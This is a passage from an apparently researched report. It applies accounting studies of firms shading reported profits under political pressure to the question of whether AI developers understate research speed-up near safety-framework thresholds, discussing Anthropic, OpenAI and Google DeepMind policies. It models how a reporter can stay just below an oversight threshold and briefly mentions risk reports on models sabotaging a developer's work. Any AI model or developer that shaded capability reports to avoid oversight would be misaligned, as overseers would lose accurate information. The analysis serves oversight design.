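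Kothari and colleagues first tried adding past return on assets, which is profit as a share of assets, to the equation. But this assumes a straight-line relationship between performance and accruals, which is probably curved. Their preferred correction was to pair each company with another in the same industry that had a similar return on assets, estimate discretionary accruals for both, and subtract the partner's estimate from the company's. If the invented steelmaker's partner had estimated discretionary accruals of −1.3 per cent, the steelmaker's estimate would shrink from −1.8 to −0.5 per cent of assets, and its apparent shading would fall from $18 million to $5 million.

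They tested this by drawing random samples from particular kinds of company, such as very large ones or ones with fast-growing sales. The companies in each sample shared no event that would make their managers shade profits, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have flagged about one sample in twenty. The standard models flagged far too many. The matched version came close to the right rate in most samples. However, they accept that some of the companies may have been managing their earnings, in which case a test that rarely flagged them was too lenient.

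Kothari and colleagues reran an existing study of companies that sell new shares, which have a reason to raise their profits first, and estimated smaller discretionary accruals. The original study had also found that the accruals reversed afterwards, but that reversal was no longer reliable with matching. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, in *The effects of firm growth*, found that ignoring growth as well as performance leads to too many false findings of earnings management. Their refined version of the Jones model still detected earnings management in a sample of companies that had restated their accounts. The corrections therefore remove some, but not all, of the apparent shading.

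### Correcting the import relief result

No one appears to have published a re-run of Jones's sample with performance matching. Matching would probably shrink her estimate, because the companies were in trouble and the bias for such companies is in the direction she was looking for. It is much harder to say whether any effect would remain.

A re-run would face a matching problem that the share-offering study did not. When one company sells new shares, a similar company in the same industry may have no reason to raise its profits that year. A tariff, however, protects every US producer of the goods, so a steelmaker's closest match is another steelmaker that also gains from looking injured. If both understate their profits by 2 per cent of assets, the matched estimate is zero. Kothari and colleagues accept that matched companies may have similar incentives, but argue that a researcher can still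 conclude that the companies under study managed their earnings no more than the others did. That conclusion is sensible for share offerings, but in an import relief case it would hide the behaviour that the study was meant to find.

Matching with struggling companies in industries that were not seeking protection would avoid this, but the comparison would be worse, since a copper producer and a paper maker with the same return on assets may have very different plant and inventories. A careful re-run would use both kinds of match and treat the results as a range.

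Even then, finding no effect would not show that Jones was wrong. Kothari and colleagues added artificial discretionary accruals to samples of 100 companies. They detected accruals worth 2 per cent of assets only about 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and accruals worth 4 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. Jones had 23 companies, and shading worth 2 per cent of assets would be more than half of the invented steelmaker's true profit. Her original test worked differently, so the comparison is rough, but a matched test on her sample could easily miss shading that mattered a great deal to the Commission.

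Renewals of protection provide another test of whether companies shade their profits. Since 1998, US regulators have reviewed each award after five years to decide whether to renew it. A company seeking renewal has to show that the protection is working and that the industry would suffer without it, so it now gains from reporting a higher profit. Godsell cites a working paper he wrote with Welker and Zhang, which found that companies lowered their reported profits when they first petitioned and raised them at the five-year review.

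This is better evidence than another set of low profits would be, because the same agency was reading the figures but the incentive had changed. However, a company is usually doing badly when it first asks for protection and may be doing better after five years of it. If the model's estimates are too low in bad years and too high in good ones, it could produce the same switch without any shading. A comparison with companies that recovered equally well but had no review to pass would help separate the two explanations.

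Managers may also have shaded some of the profits for reasons unrelated to the Commission. Managers who are going to report a bad year anyway sometimes put as many charges into it as they can, so that later years look better. Steel and car companies were also asking their unions for concessions in the early 1980s, and low profits helped their case. Improving the accruals model can't rule out these motives, because in both cases managers really would have chosen to report lower profits.

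### What import relief offers that company size does not

Import relief investigations still test the hypothesis much better than comparisons of large and small companies do. An investigation has a date, so Jones could compare a company with itself in earlier years, although industries tend to influence that date by petitioning after bad years. It was also clear in advance that companies would benefit from reporting lower profits, whereas a company's size does not show whether it gains politically from reporting more profit or less.

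Finally, the law specified profit, so Jones knew which figure officials would read. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found more shading where accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff. Someone testing an AI developer's reports for understatement may first have to work out which figure, if any, officials will act on.

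## Later studies of firms under political pressure

Companies under antitrust investigation have the same reason to report low profits as companies seeking import relief. The two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, used to cite high accounting profits as evidence of monopoly power. In *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals*, Cahan (1992) tested whether companies lowered their reported profits while under investigation.

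His 48 companies had all been investigated for monopoly-related offences. He estimated normal accruals much as Jones did, but pooled all the companies over 15 years. His equation also had a separate term for each company and each year, so that permanently low accruals at one company, or low accruals at every company in a recession, would not be mistaken for deliberate understatement of profits. A further term for the years of investigation was negative and statistically significant, which means that the companies' accruals were lower in those years than in others.

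Cahan also examined matched companies that the agencies had not investigated. Their discretionary accruals did not change while the companies they were matched with were under investigation. A downturn or a new accounting rule that affected both groups therefore probably does not explain the investigated companies' lower accruals.

Cahan's result is also less vulnerable than Jones's to the problem of struggling companies. Companies suspected of monopoly are more likely to be doing well, and the usual models tend to overestimate discretionary accruals in good years, which would hide shading. But a company that expects to lose an antitrust case may have to charge the likely penalty against profit before paying it. If Cahan's measure of accruals included such charges, an honest company under investigation could look as if it were shading.

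Makar and Alam, in *The Valuation Of Discretionary Accruals And Antitrust Merger Investigations*, used a measure that leaves out legal penalties. They studied 123 mining and manufacturing companies whose mergers antitrust agencies had investigated between 1973 and 1992, focusing on the year after each case's initial outcome, when a company might still be appealing or facing further action. On average, discretionary accruals lowered profit by 1.7 per cent of assets, but the companies varied so much that chance could easily have produced this result. Among the 71 that settled, the average reduction was 1.5 per cent and statistically significant.

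Even that result is weak. The median settling company's discretionary accruals were only −0.2 per cent of assets, and 47 per cent of these companies had positive discretionary accruals, so a minority of companies account for most of the average. More than 83 per cent of the settling companies also agreed to sell part or all of the business in dispute. Selling a division removes its stock and unpaid customer bills from the balance sheet, which would show up as negative accruals in Makar and Alam's measure.

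### Companies facing a new law

A threatened law can put a whole industry under pressure at once. Congress largely freed US cable television companies from price regulation in 1984, and customers then complained about price rises and poor service. In 1990 the House of Representatives voted to bring regulation back, but the Senate blocked a similar bill. In October 1992 Congress passed a new Cable Act over the president's veto. *The Theory of Political Costs and the Cable Television Industry* (Galligan, 1995) examined 23 listed cable companies' accounts from the years before the Act.

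Galligan found that the companies' discretionary accruals lowered their profits while Congress was scrutinising them, but this result depended on how she specified the model. She measured accruals with and without deferred tax (tax that a company charges against profit now and pays later) and tried several equations for normal accruals. None of these choices is obviously right, so the result is weaker than if it had held under all of them.

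Galligan compared cable companies with one another instead of with companies in other industries. Shading was greater at companies that depended more on cable, but anything that hurt the whole cable industry would also have hurt those companies most. Her other comparison is more informative, though its results were less consistent. Companies that stood to lose more from the proposed rules, such as those that charged high prices, also tended to shade more, and a slump in the industry would not obviously produce that pattern.

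Chemical companies faced a similar threat from the Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated sites. Cahan, Chavis and Elmendorf (1997) reported that chemical companies lowered their accruals while Congress was considering the law. *Earnings Management to Minimize Superfund Clean-up and Transaction Costs* (Johnston and Rock, 2005) covers the period after the law took effect, using a sample of 612 companies that the Environmental Protection Agency had identified as potentially responsible for a site. The companies with the strongest incentive to look poor used accruals to lower their reported profits in the years when the agency identified them.

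This sample is much larger than the others, but a company that is identified also takes on a real debt, and an honest company would charge some of it against profit. Johnston and Rock also tested whether companies behaved differently when the agency changed how it enforced the law, and found only modest evidence that they did.

### Antidumping petitions in the European Union

Godsell and colleagues applied the import relief test to EU companies that had filed antidumping petitions. EU officials typically examine about four years of accounts and compare the industry's profits before the alleged dumping with its profits during it. A company that wants to look injured therefore gains by raising its profit in the early years as well as lowering it in the later ones.

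Welker described the preliminary findings in a QSB Insight interview, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. After allowing for sales and cash flow, the researchers found that unexplained accruals raised the petitioners' reported profit by about 1 per cent of assets in the early years and lowered it by about 1 per cent in the later ones. Suppose a company has assets of €500 million and earns €30 million every year. With accruals of this size, it would report €35 million and then €25 million, an apparent fall of more than a quarter.

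Performance also declines in an industry that imports have really injured, and errors in the accruals model could then produce the same pattern. The EU's method of setting tariffs helps to rule this out. The EU calculates a dumping margin, based on how far the foreign companies undercut prices, and an injury margin, the tariff needed to undo the harm to local producers. It then imposes the smaller of the two. If the injury margin is 12 per cent, looking more injured could raise the tariff when the dumping margin is 30 per cent, but not when it is 8 per cent.

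According to QSB Insight, companies can probably predict which margin will apply, and the shading was concentrated in cases where the injury margin set the tariff. Real injury is unlikely to explain this, because the injury margin sets the tariff only when it is the smaller of the two. These industries were therefore, if anything, less badly injured than the others. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that companies were responding to how officials would use the figure.

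Companies understated their profits less when more of them had joined the petition or when they were further apart, which Godsell and colleagues attribute to free-riding and poor coordination. A tariff protects every producer, but each company bears the risk of understating its own profits. If one of two equal-sized petitioners hides profit worth 2 per cent of its assets, the industry's average return on assets falls by 1 percentage point. With twenty petitioners, it falls by only 0.1 points. These problems would do little to restrain the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because each one's report could change how legislators see the industry.

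Companies understated their earnings more when the petition targeted a country that imported more from their home country. Godsell and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the threat of retaliation affects companies' incentives. Officials who fear a trade dispute may want stronger proof of injury before they act.

Welker also said in the same interview that, in separate US data, companies that lowered their reported profits in the injury period were more likely to win their cases. If doing so helped them win, that would be rare evidence that officials take reported profits at face value. But companies that imports had really injured would also tend to have low accruals and to win.

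### Companies with two audiences

A company that petitions trade officials often has to report the same profit figure to them and to its investors. A low profit helps its petition but hurts its share price. *Earnings Management In European Firms*, a 2015 conference version of the EU study, found that understating profits was concentrated in private companies, which do not have a share price to protect.

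The model in the section on the political cost hypothesis shows why a private company would understate its profit more than a listed one. A company reports x + (b − c)/k, where x is its true profit, b is what investors pay for each reported dollar, c is what each reported dollar costs it politically and k is the cost of shading the figure. Suppose two companies each have an x of $100 million, a c of 0.14 and a k of 0.01. The private one has little to gain from impressing investors, so its b is 0.04 and it reports $90 million. The listed one has a b of 0.10 and reports $96 million. If the listed company is about to sell new shares, its b might rise to 0.13, and it would report $99 million.

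The companies in the EU study also fitted the last part of this prediction, as those that raised equity or debt shaded less. This effect appears in both the conference version and the abstract of the published paper. The published abstract does not mention the contrast between private and listed companies, which is a reason to give that contrast less weight.

The contrast could also arise because listed companies usually face more scrutiny from auditors and analysts, which may make shading harder for them. If the listed company's b were 0.04, the same as the private one's, but its k were 0.025, it would again report $96 million. The effect of raising money is better evidence that investors restrain shading, but not conclusive, because lenders and share buyers also check the accounts before they pay, and a company that can raise money may simply be healthier.

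Investors discourage a company from understating its results only if they rely on the same figures as officials. A private company with a few lenders can tell them in confidence that business is better than its accounts suggest. A listed company cannot easily tell thousands of shareholders the same thing without officials hearing it too. Investors in AI developers also have reason to want high figures, but they will do less to prevent understatement if the developer shows them better numbers in private.

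### Events that companies did not cause

Companies decide when to petition for protection, and antitrust agencies may choose their targets partly because of their profits. Either choice can make it hard to separate the effect of political pressure from the effect of whatever prompted it. Two studies avoided this problem by using political events that the companies did not cause.

*Powerful Politicians, Political Costs, and Income Smoothing* (Jung, 2015) examines how companies' reporting changed when a US senator from their home state became chair of an influential committee. These companies may receive favours, which attract criticism, especially if the companies then report very large profits. The promotions happened in different states in different years, so Jung could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in home-state companies' reporting with the change over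 the same years at companies elsewhere.

Home-state companies smoothed their profits while the senator was chair and did so less after the senator left. The effect was stronger for companies that stood to receive more favours. Smoothing means reporting less in very good years and more in poor ones, so it hides peaks without necessarily lowering the total. However, favours such as long government contracts could also make profits steadier without companies adjusting their reported figures. A difference-in-differences design cannot separate these explanations, because the favours and the scrutiny start together.

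*Local soldier fatalities and war profiteers* (Boland and Godsell, 2020) studied how US defence companies responded to the deaths of local soldiers. Large profits from a war look worse in a community that has just lost a soldier, and which communities lose soldiers is close to random. After local deaths, the companies used accruals to lower their reported profits by 1.17 per cent of total assets. This is probably the best evidence that political pressure itself causes companies to understate their profits, because a death may change how people in one town regard a weapons maker but is unlikely to change how many weapons the government orders.

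### Weak results and missing replications

*Political costs and earnings management*, a study of Tunisian companies, found only part of what the hypothesis predicts. Executives' political connections had no direct relation to how companies managed their earnings. But companies without connections and companies under state control did try to lower their reported profits, especially under the former government, when they faced high political costs.

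Gupta, Kushwaha and colleagues (2024), in *Does firm-level political risk influence earnings management?*, describe earlier results on political uncertainty as mixed. They found that companies more exposed to political risk manage their earnings more, through both accruals and real decisions such as when to spend. But earnings management can raise or lower profit, so more of it does not necessarily mean more understatement.

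*E vs. G*, a working paper on China, suggests that checking one figure can lead companies to distort another. When China introduced automatic monitoring of air pollution, polluting companies managed their earnings more than other companies did, and the heaviest polluters were more likely to lower their reported earnings. *E vs. G* interprets this as companies substituting one way of avoiding regulation for another. If the interpretation is right, an AI developer whose automation figures an outside evaluator checks might distort its speed-up figures instead.

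Publication bias is harder to assess. Researchers and journals may be more willing to publish studies that find shading than studies that do not. *Strategic manoeuvres in the political arena* (2025), a review of 23 articles published between 1991 and 2022, concludes that political costs significantly affect reported earnings. Its abstract does not mention a test for publication bias, and no one appears to have published such a test for these studies.

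If accruals models gave false positives 5 per cent of the time, publication bias alone could hardly have produced all 23 positive results, because it would have taken about 460 studies. But the models give false positives more often than that when companies' performance is unusual. At a rate of 30 per cent, about 77 studies would be enough, which is still a lot of unpublished work but not an implausible amount.

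Publication bias is more likely to have exaggerated the size of the effect. A study of 23 companies can usually reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so small studies that underestimated the shading may never have been published. The simplest check would be to repeat an old test on new companies, but most of the researchers discussed here studied a new kind of event instead.

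### When companies shade, and by how much

Companies seem to adjust their reported earnings mainly while someone with power over them is paying attention. The investigated companies in Cahan's study had lower accruals during the investigation than in other years, and the companies in Jung's study smoothed their earnings less after the senator gave up the chair. If AI developers behave the same way, their understatement of research acceleration should be greatest just before a vote, a hearing or a decision about a model's release, and an average over several years could miss it.

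The estimates mostly fall between 1 and 2 per cent of assets. This is a large share of profit, since the merger companies in Makar and Alam's study had average net income of 6.2 per cent of assets. The estimates may be similar partly because of the method. Accruals models often miss understatement of less than about 2 per cent in small samples, so researchers are unlikely to report much smaller effects.

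The evidence on what restrains companies from shading their figures is thinner and comes mostly from the EU study. Companies shaded less when they also needed to impress investors, when they shared the benefit with many others, and when the figure did not affect the outcome. The conference version reported more shading in countries with better legal enforcement or regulatory quality. That result is puzzling because the same EU authorities decide every case. The published abstract does not repeat it.

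### What accounting researchers can use

Accounting researchers could detect shading of this size only because of the records that companies have to keep. Accounting standards define profit and limit how a company may calculate it, so two companies' figures are roughly comparable. Welker called standards that would eliminate shading "an impossibility", because accounts will always include managers' estimates. But existing standards do confine it to particular estimates, such as bad debts and depreciation, where researchers can look for it. AI developers have no agreed definition of research speed-up, so a developer can lower its figure by changing what it measures.

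Audits give researchers a cash flow figure, which is harder to distort than profit because auditors can check it against bank statements. An AI developer's spending on computing power is probably its easiest figure to verify, but the relationship between that spending and research progress is disputed.

Because accruals tend to reverse, a researcher can also look for a rise in profit after the political pressure has passed. But a firm that understates its AI speed-up need not report a higher one later, and if it does, the increase could mean that AI had improved.

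Finally, accounting researchers have decades of comparable data. Cahan had up to 720 annual observations, from 48 companies over 15 years, so he could estimate what was normal for each company before looking for departures from it. The automation percentages that Anthropic published in 2026 cover only February to August. Even if every leading developer published such figures for several years, there would be too few companies for their errors to average out. Anyone looking for understatement in AI would have to compare what each developer published with its internal records.

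## Capability thresholds that developers judge for themselves

In most of the accounting studies, the political cost to a company rose gradually with the profit it reported. An AI developer can also face a sudden cost when its model reaches a capability threshold in its safety framework. It may then have to build new defences or stop training, whereas a model just short of the threshold triggers no extra duties. The developer usually judges for itself whether its model has reached the threshold.

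In economics, a notch is a point where a small rise in a reported figure brings a large jump in cost. For example, if a welfare benefit stops entirely once a family's income passes a limit, families near the limit have a strong reason to report slightly less income.

### Reporting just below the threshold

In the linear model described earlier, a company hides the same amount whatever its true figure. With a notch, the amount depends on how far the true figure is above the threshold. Let x be a developer's true research speed-up, T the threshold and C the cost of crossing it. Shading the figure from x down to T costs k(x − T)²/2. The developer shades when this is less than C, which means when

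x < T + √(2C/k)

Suppose the threshold is a speed-up of 2.0 times, crossing it costs $50 million and k is 400 (in millions of dollars). The square root of 100/400 is 0.5, so a developer with a true speed-up between 2.0 and 2.5 reports just under 2.0. At 2.3, for example, it spends $18 million on shading to avoid the $50 million cost of crossing. At 2.6 the shading would cost $72 million, so it reports that it has crossed. A developer at 1.9 is below the threshold and has no reason to shade its report.

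Readers can therefore trust a high report more than a low one. A developer that reports a speed-up of 3.0 probably believes that figure, but one that reports 1.95 could have a true speed-up anywhere between 1.95 and 2.5. With thousands of reports, a researcher could look for bunching, an unusual cluster just below 2.0 with a gap above it, but there are too few leading AI developers for such a pattern to show.

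Developers understate their speed-ups more when crossing a threshold costs more. If crossing cost $200 million, the developer would understate any speed-up of up to 3.0. A vague threshold has the same effect because it makes understating easier.

The model leaves out the chance of being caught. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the truth comes out, and this would cost the developer $160 million in lawsuits and lost trust, the expected loss is $32 million. Shading is then worthwhile only if its other cost is under $18 million, and the developer declares any speed-up above 2.3. If the expected loss were more than $50 million, the developer would never shade.

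The chance that an understatement is exposed depends partly on how many staff know about it. Researchers who use a model every day have their own idea of how much it helps, so a company with hundreds of them would struggle to hide a large gap between the true and reported figures. They are less likely to object to a small gap. An engineer who thinks the true figure is 2.1, but that the reported 1.9 is a defensible estimate, has little to report.

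The model also ignores reputation, which could raise or lower C. It would lower C if a developer attracted investors by announcing a large speed-up, or gained trust by declaring a threshold crossed when it could have stayed silent.

Finally, the model covers only one report. A developer whose models keep improving will probably pass the 2.5 threshold before long, so shading its estimate only postpones the consequences of crossing. The delay is still useful if the developer uses it to build the safeguards it will need or to change the policy that requires them.

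### Anthropic's thresholds before February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's safety framework until February 2026, set two thresholds for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in computing power used to train AI models, with better methods counted as extra computing power.

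Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold would be met if the company observed or projected two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate in a single year. Anthropic estimated that over that period the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run another threefold. Multiplied together, these give effective scaling of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

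At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from most thieves, but not from state programmes that targeted the company. It also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explained how it had reduced them. The security requirement was much stricter at AI R&D-5, where Anthropic had to protect the weights from state-level attackers at minimum. It expected to need an affirmative case there as well.

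Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to stop if it reached AI R&D-5 without the required security. Under an escape clause in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. In the notch model, the escape clause limits C to the burden of making that admission, but only when a competitor is equally advanced and less careful.

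Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule should have reduced understatement because uncertain results counted as crossing, but the same two people judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

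This rule became harder to apply in early 2026. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. But it said that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, such as the small staff survey described earlier. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

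Anthropic had little to gain from finding that its model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had activated the required security standard for its relevant models in May 2025, and the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would. Declaring the threshold crossed would have led to publicity and a further assessment of how close the model was to AI R&D-5, but not to a pause. If the policy's consequences led Anthropic to understate anything, it is more likely to have done so in its judgements about AI R&D-5.

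### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky has described the pressure that these consequences created. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its policy, and then led the rewrite that replaced it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his own views, not the company's.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross AI R&D-5 or CBRN-4, a threshold for helping state programmes develop biological or similar weapons. People generally understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build those defences in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be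 similar.

Karnofsky also thought that a pause would achieve little unless other developers joined it. He saw a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet persuade others that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded to outsiders, while its competitors worked harder and probably found it easier to raise money.

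A finding that a model had crossed either threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, he believed, of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wished the company were not in that position.

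Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic's risk assessments were under pressure is good evidence that the incentive existed. He advised on how Anthropic applied the policy, and a company gains nothing obvious from an employee saying this. However, he had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, and the pressure is one of his main arguments for it, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure.

Other sources add little independent support. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company would struggle to build alone. It did not mention pressure on the people who assessed its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list the incentive not to declare that a threshold has been reached among the justifications for the change, but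 they refer readers to Karnofsky for the detail.

His account is much weaker evidence on whether Anthropic understated anything. He says the company did not make unreasonable calls, and he may be right, but he would be unlikely to say otherwise in public. His claim is also compatible with the hard case described earlier, in which every judgement is defensible but all of them lean the same way. And one person's account of one company cannot show how other developers behave.

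In May 2025 Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear, which counts slightly in its favour. But by its own account the safeguards that followed were feasible without undue burden, and the notch model predicts that a developer will declare a threshold crossed when doing so imposes little burden. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if declaring had meant a pause.

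The cost that Karnofsky describes is also not quite political, because it came from Anthropic's own promise. That promise resembles the loan conditions that, in Watts and Zimmerman's theory, also give managers a reason to distort a figure. Public criticism made the promise harder to abandon quietly, but no government was threatening to enforce it.

### One threshold in place of two

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, two weeks after the finding on Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped AI R&D-4 and kept a single threshold close to AI R&D-5. Williams and Freund report that a model would now reach this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

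The wording did not last. Some readers thought it could mean doubling the productivity of researchers instead of doubling the rate of progress. The difference mattered, because Anthropic's own staff already put the gain in their output at about fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, made clear that the company meant the rate of progress. Its models would cross the threshold if either of two things happened:

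- They could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress ran at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation was plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend could lead to even faster progress.

The clarification was reasonable, given the gap between researchers' output and the speed of progress described earlier.

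Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the threshold harder to meet in July. Progress must now also run at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues, whereas in April this only had to be possible.

Suppose the fastest rate of progress before AI helped was 1.0. Computing power then becomes harder to buy, and the rate without AI would fall to 0.4, but AI triples it to 1.2. This would cross the threshold under the April wording, which requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Under the July wording, the rate would have to reach 2.0, double the earlier peak, so Anthropic would truthfully report that its models had not crossed the threshold even though AI had tripled the rate of progress. A finding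 that the threshold has not been crossed therefore no longer implies that AI has less than doubled the rate.

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If a slowdown from other causes cancels out the acceleration from AI, progress might continue at a steady rate. This is a sensible reason for the new comparison, which also leaves less discretion in one respect, because outsiders can check a past rate of progress more easily than an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

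Even so, the change shows that a developer that both sets and judges a threshold can avoid declaring that it has crossed it by raising T instead of lowering x. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 lets the developer avoid the same consequences as hiding half a point of speed-up would, without misreporting any figure. Anthropic published its change with an explanation, so readers could at least see that the standard had moved.

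By July, though, crossing the threshold required much less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy, which weakens any suspicion about the motive. The company's plans for the threshold now include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published Risk Reports that outsiders review. Protecting the weights from the strongest attackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

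Anthropic still commits to delay its models in some circumstances. If it has reached the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will reach it soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can make that argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

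Both commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The old policy required Anthropic to act unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold, but it now has to delay only if it has good evidence about other companies. The pressure that Karnofsky described may therefore have moved, because a company that wants to avoid a delay can now doubt the size of its lead instead of its own model's abilities.

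The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final judgement. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Under the July version, at least 200 employees see the fully unredacted reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic says that some material is too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. In the notch model, fewer informed staff would lower the chance of being caught, though 200 is still a lot of people to mislead.

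### Distorting incentive or binding constraint

Karnofsky thinks the February rewrite removed a distorting incentive. He argues that it will be easier to be honest in Risk Reports when certain conclusions no longer lead to "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences." He also thinks no leading AI company would really have paused for long because of such a policy, so the old promise made honesty harder and did little for safety.

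Williams and Freund partly agree. They first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer an honest admission of the company's limits to commitments it would not keep. But they would have liked more unconditional commitments, and they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

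A long comment beneath Karnofsky's post makes a sharper criticism. The commenter writes that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and regards the change as a meaningful breach of a promise. Employees had also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The commenter had replied at the time that such protection was unachievable, and that the company would probably change the requirement before it had to meet it. In the commenter's view, Anthropic removed a requirement that would soon have constrained it.

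The two readings agree on most of the facts. Karnofsky and the commenter both think that the security requirement was out of reach, and both expected it to apply fairly soon if AI kept improving. A promised pause restrains a developer only if pausing would harm it, and that same harm gives the developer a reason to deny that it has reached the threshold. Anthropic could not have removed this incentive without also removing the restraint. Whether it should have removed both is a question about how to design such policies.

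The timing is also inconclusive. The rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic admitted that AI R&D-4 was getting hard to rule out, which looks suspicious. But Karnofsky says that he began pushing for it a year earlier, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have set a worse example for other companies.

The distortion argument explains the end of the pause commitment better than the loss of the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic's models were closest to that threshold, and the company could have met the requirements for crossing it, so the threshold created little pressure to understate the models' capabilities. It would also have required Anthropic to state publicly whether AI could do a junior researcher's job, and to write an affirmative case if so. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing that case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the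 same analysis.

Part of the old duty survives in the new policy's category for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. Anthropic expects to be able to argue strongly that its models will not do so, but that argument concerns how the models behave. A reader can no longer learn from Anthropic's thresholds whether AI has reached the level of a junior researcher, or anything else about its research ability short of replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible. Several thresholds that each add small duties would probably also distort its reports less than one that adds large duties.

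### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, High, if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Such a model required stronger security. The upper threshold, Critical, was fully automated AI research, and at that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

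A model could reach Critical by being a research agent better than human scientists. It could also qualify by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

The test based on speed applies late by design. Suppose OpenAI reached five times its 2024 pace and waited four months to be sure the pace would last. By then it would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace, using systems that had not yet triggered the halt. A speed-up of three or four times would never trigger the halt, however long it lasted. The test based on a superhuman research agent could apply sooner, but people can disagree for a long time about whether an agent is better than human scientists.

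OpenAI also judged these thresholds itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a committee of the board oversaw them. Because crossing a threshold would require a halt, the notch model predicts the kind of pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. The long wait would make it easier to give in to that pressure, since a company could say in good faith that it needed another month of data.

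The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly comparable cost. Reaching either called for stronger security and a review of the safety case, the company's written argument that the risks were acceptable. The framework also called for this review before large-scale use inside the company. Google's own governance bodies carried out the reviews. The company therefore had to decide for itself what counted as "substantially faster", and a lower estimate of the speed-up would have spared it work.

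## What a high figure would cost a developer under current law and politics

The political cost hypothesis mainly concerns costs imposed by governments, not by a developer's own safety framework. None of the main laws on advanced AI in the United States and the European Union, including those that take effect in 2027, imposes a duty on a developer because it has measured a particular research speed-up. The duties begin when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power, earns a certain revenue or finds a certain kind of risk. The political cost of a high figure therefore depends mostly on what politicians might do next.

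### What triggers the duties

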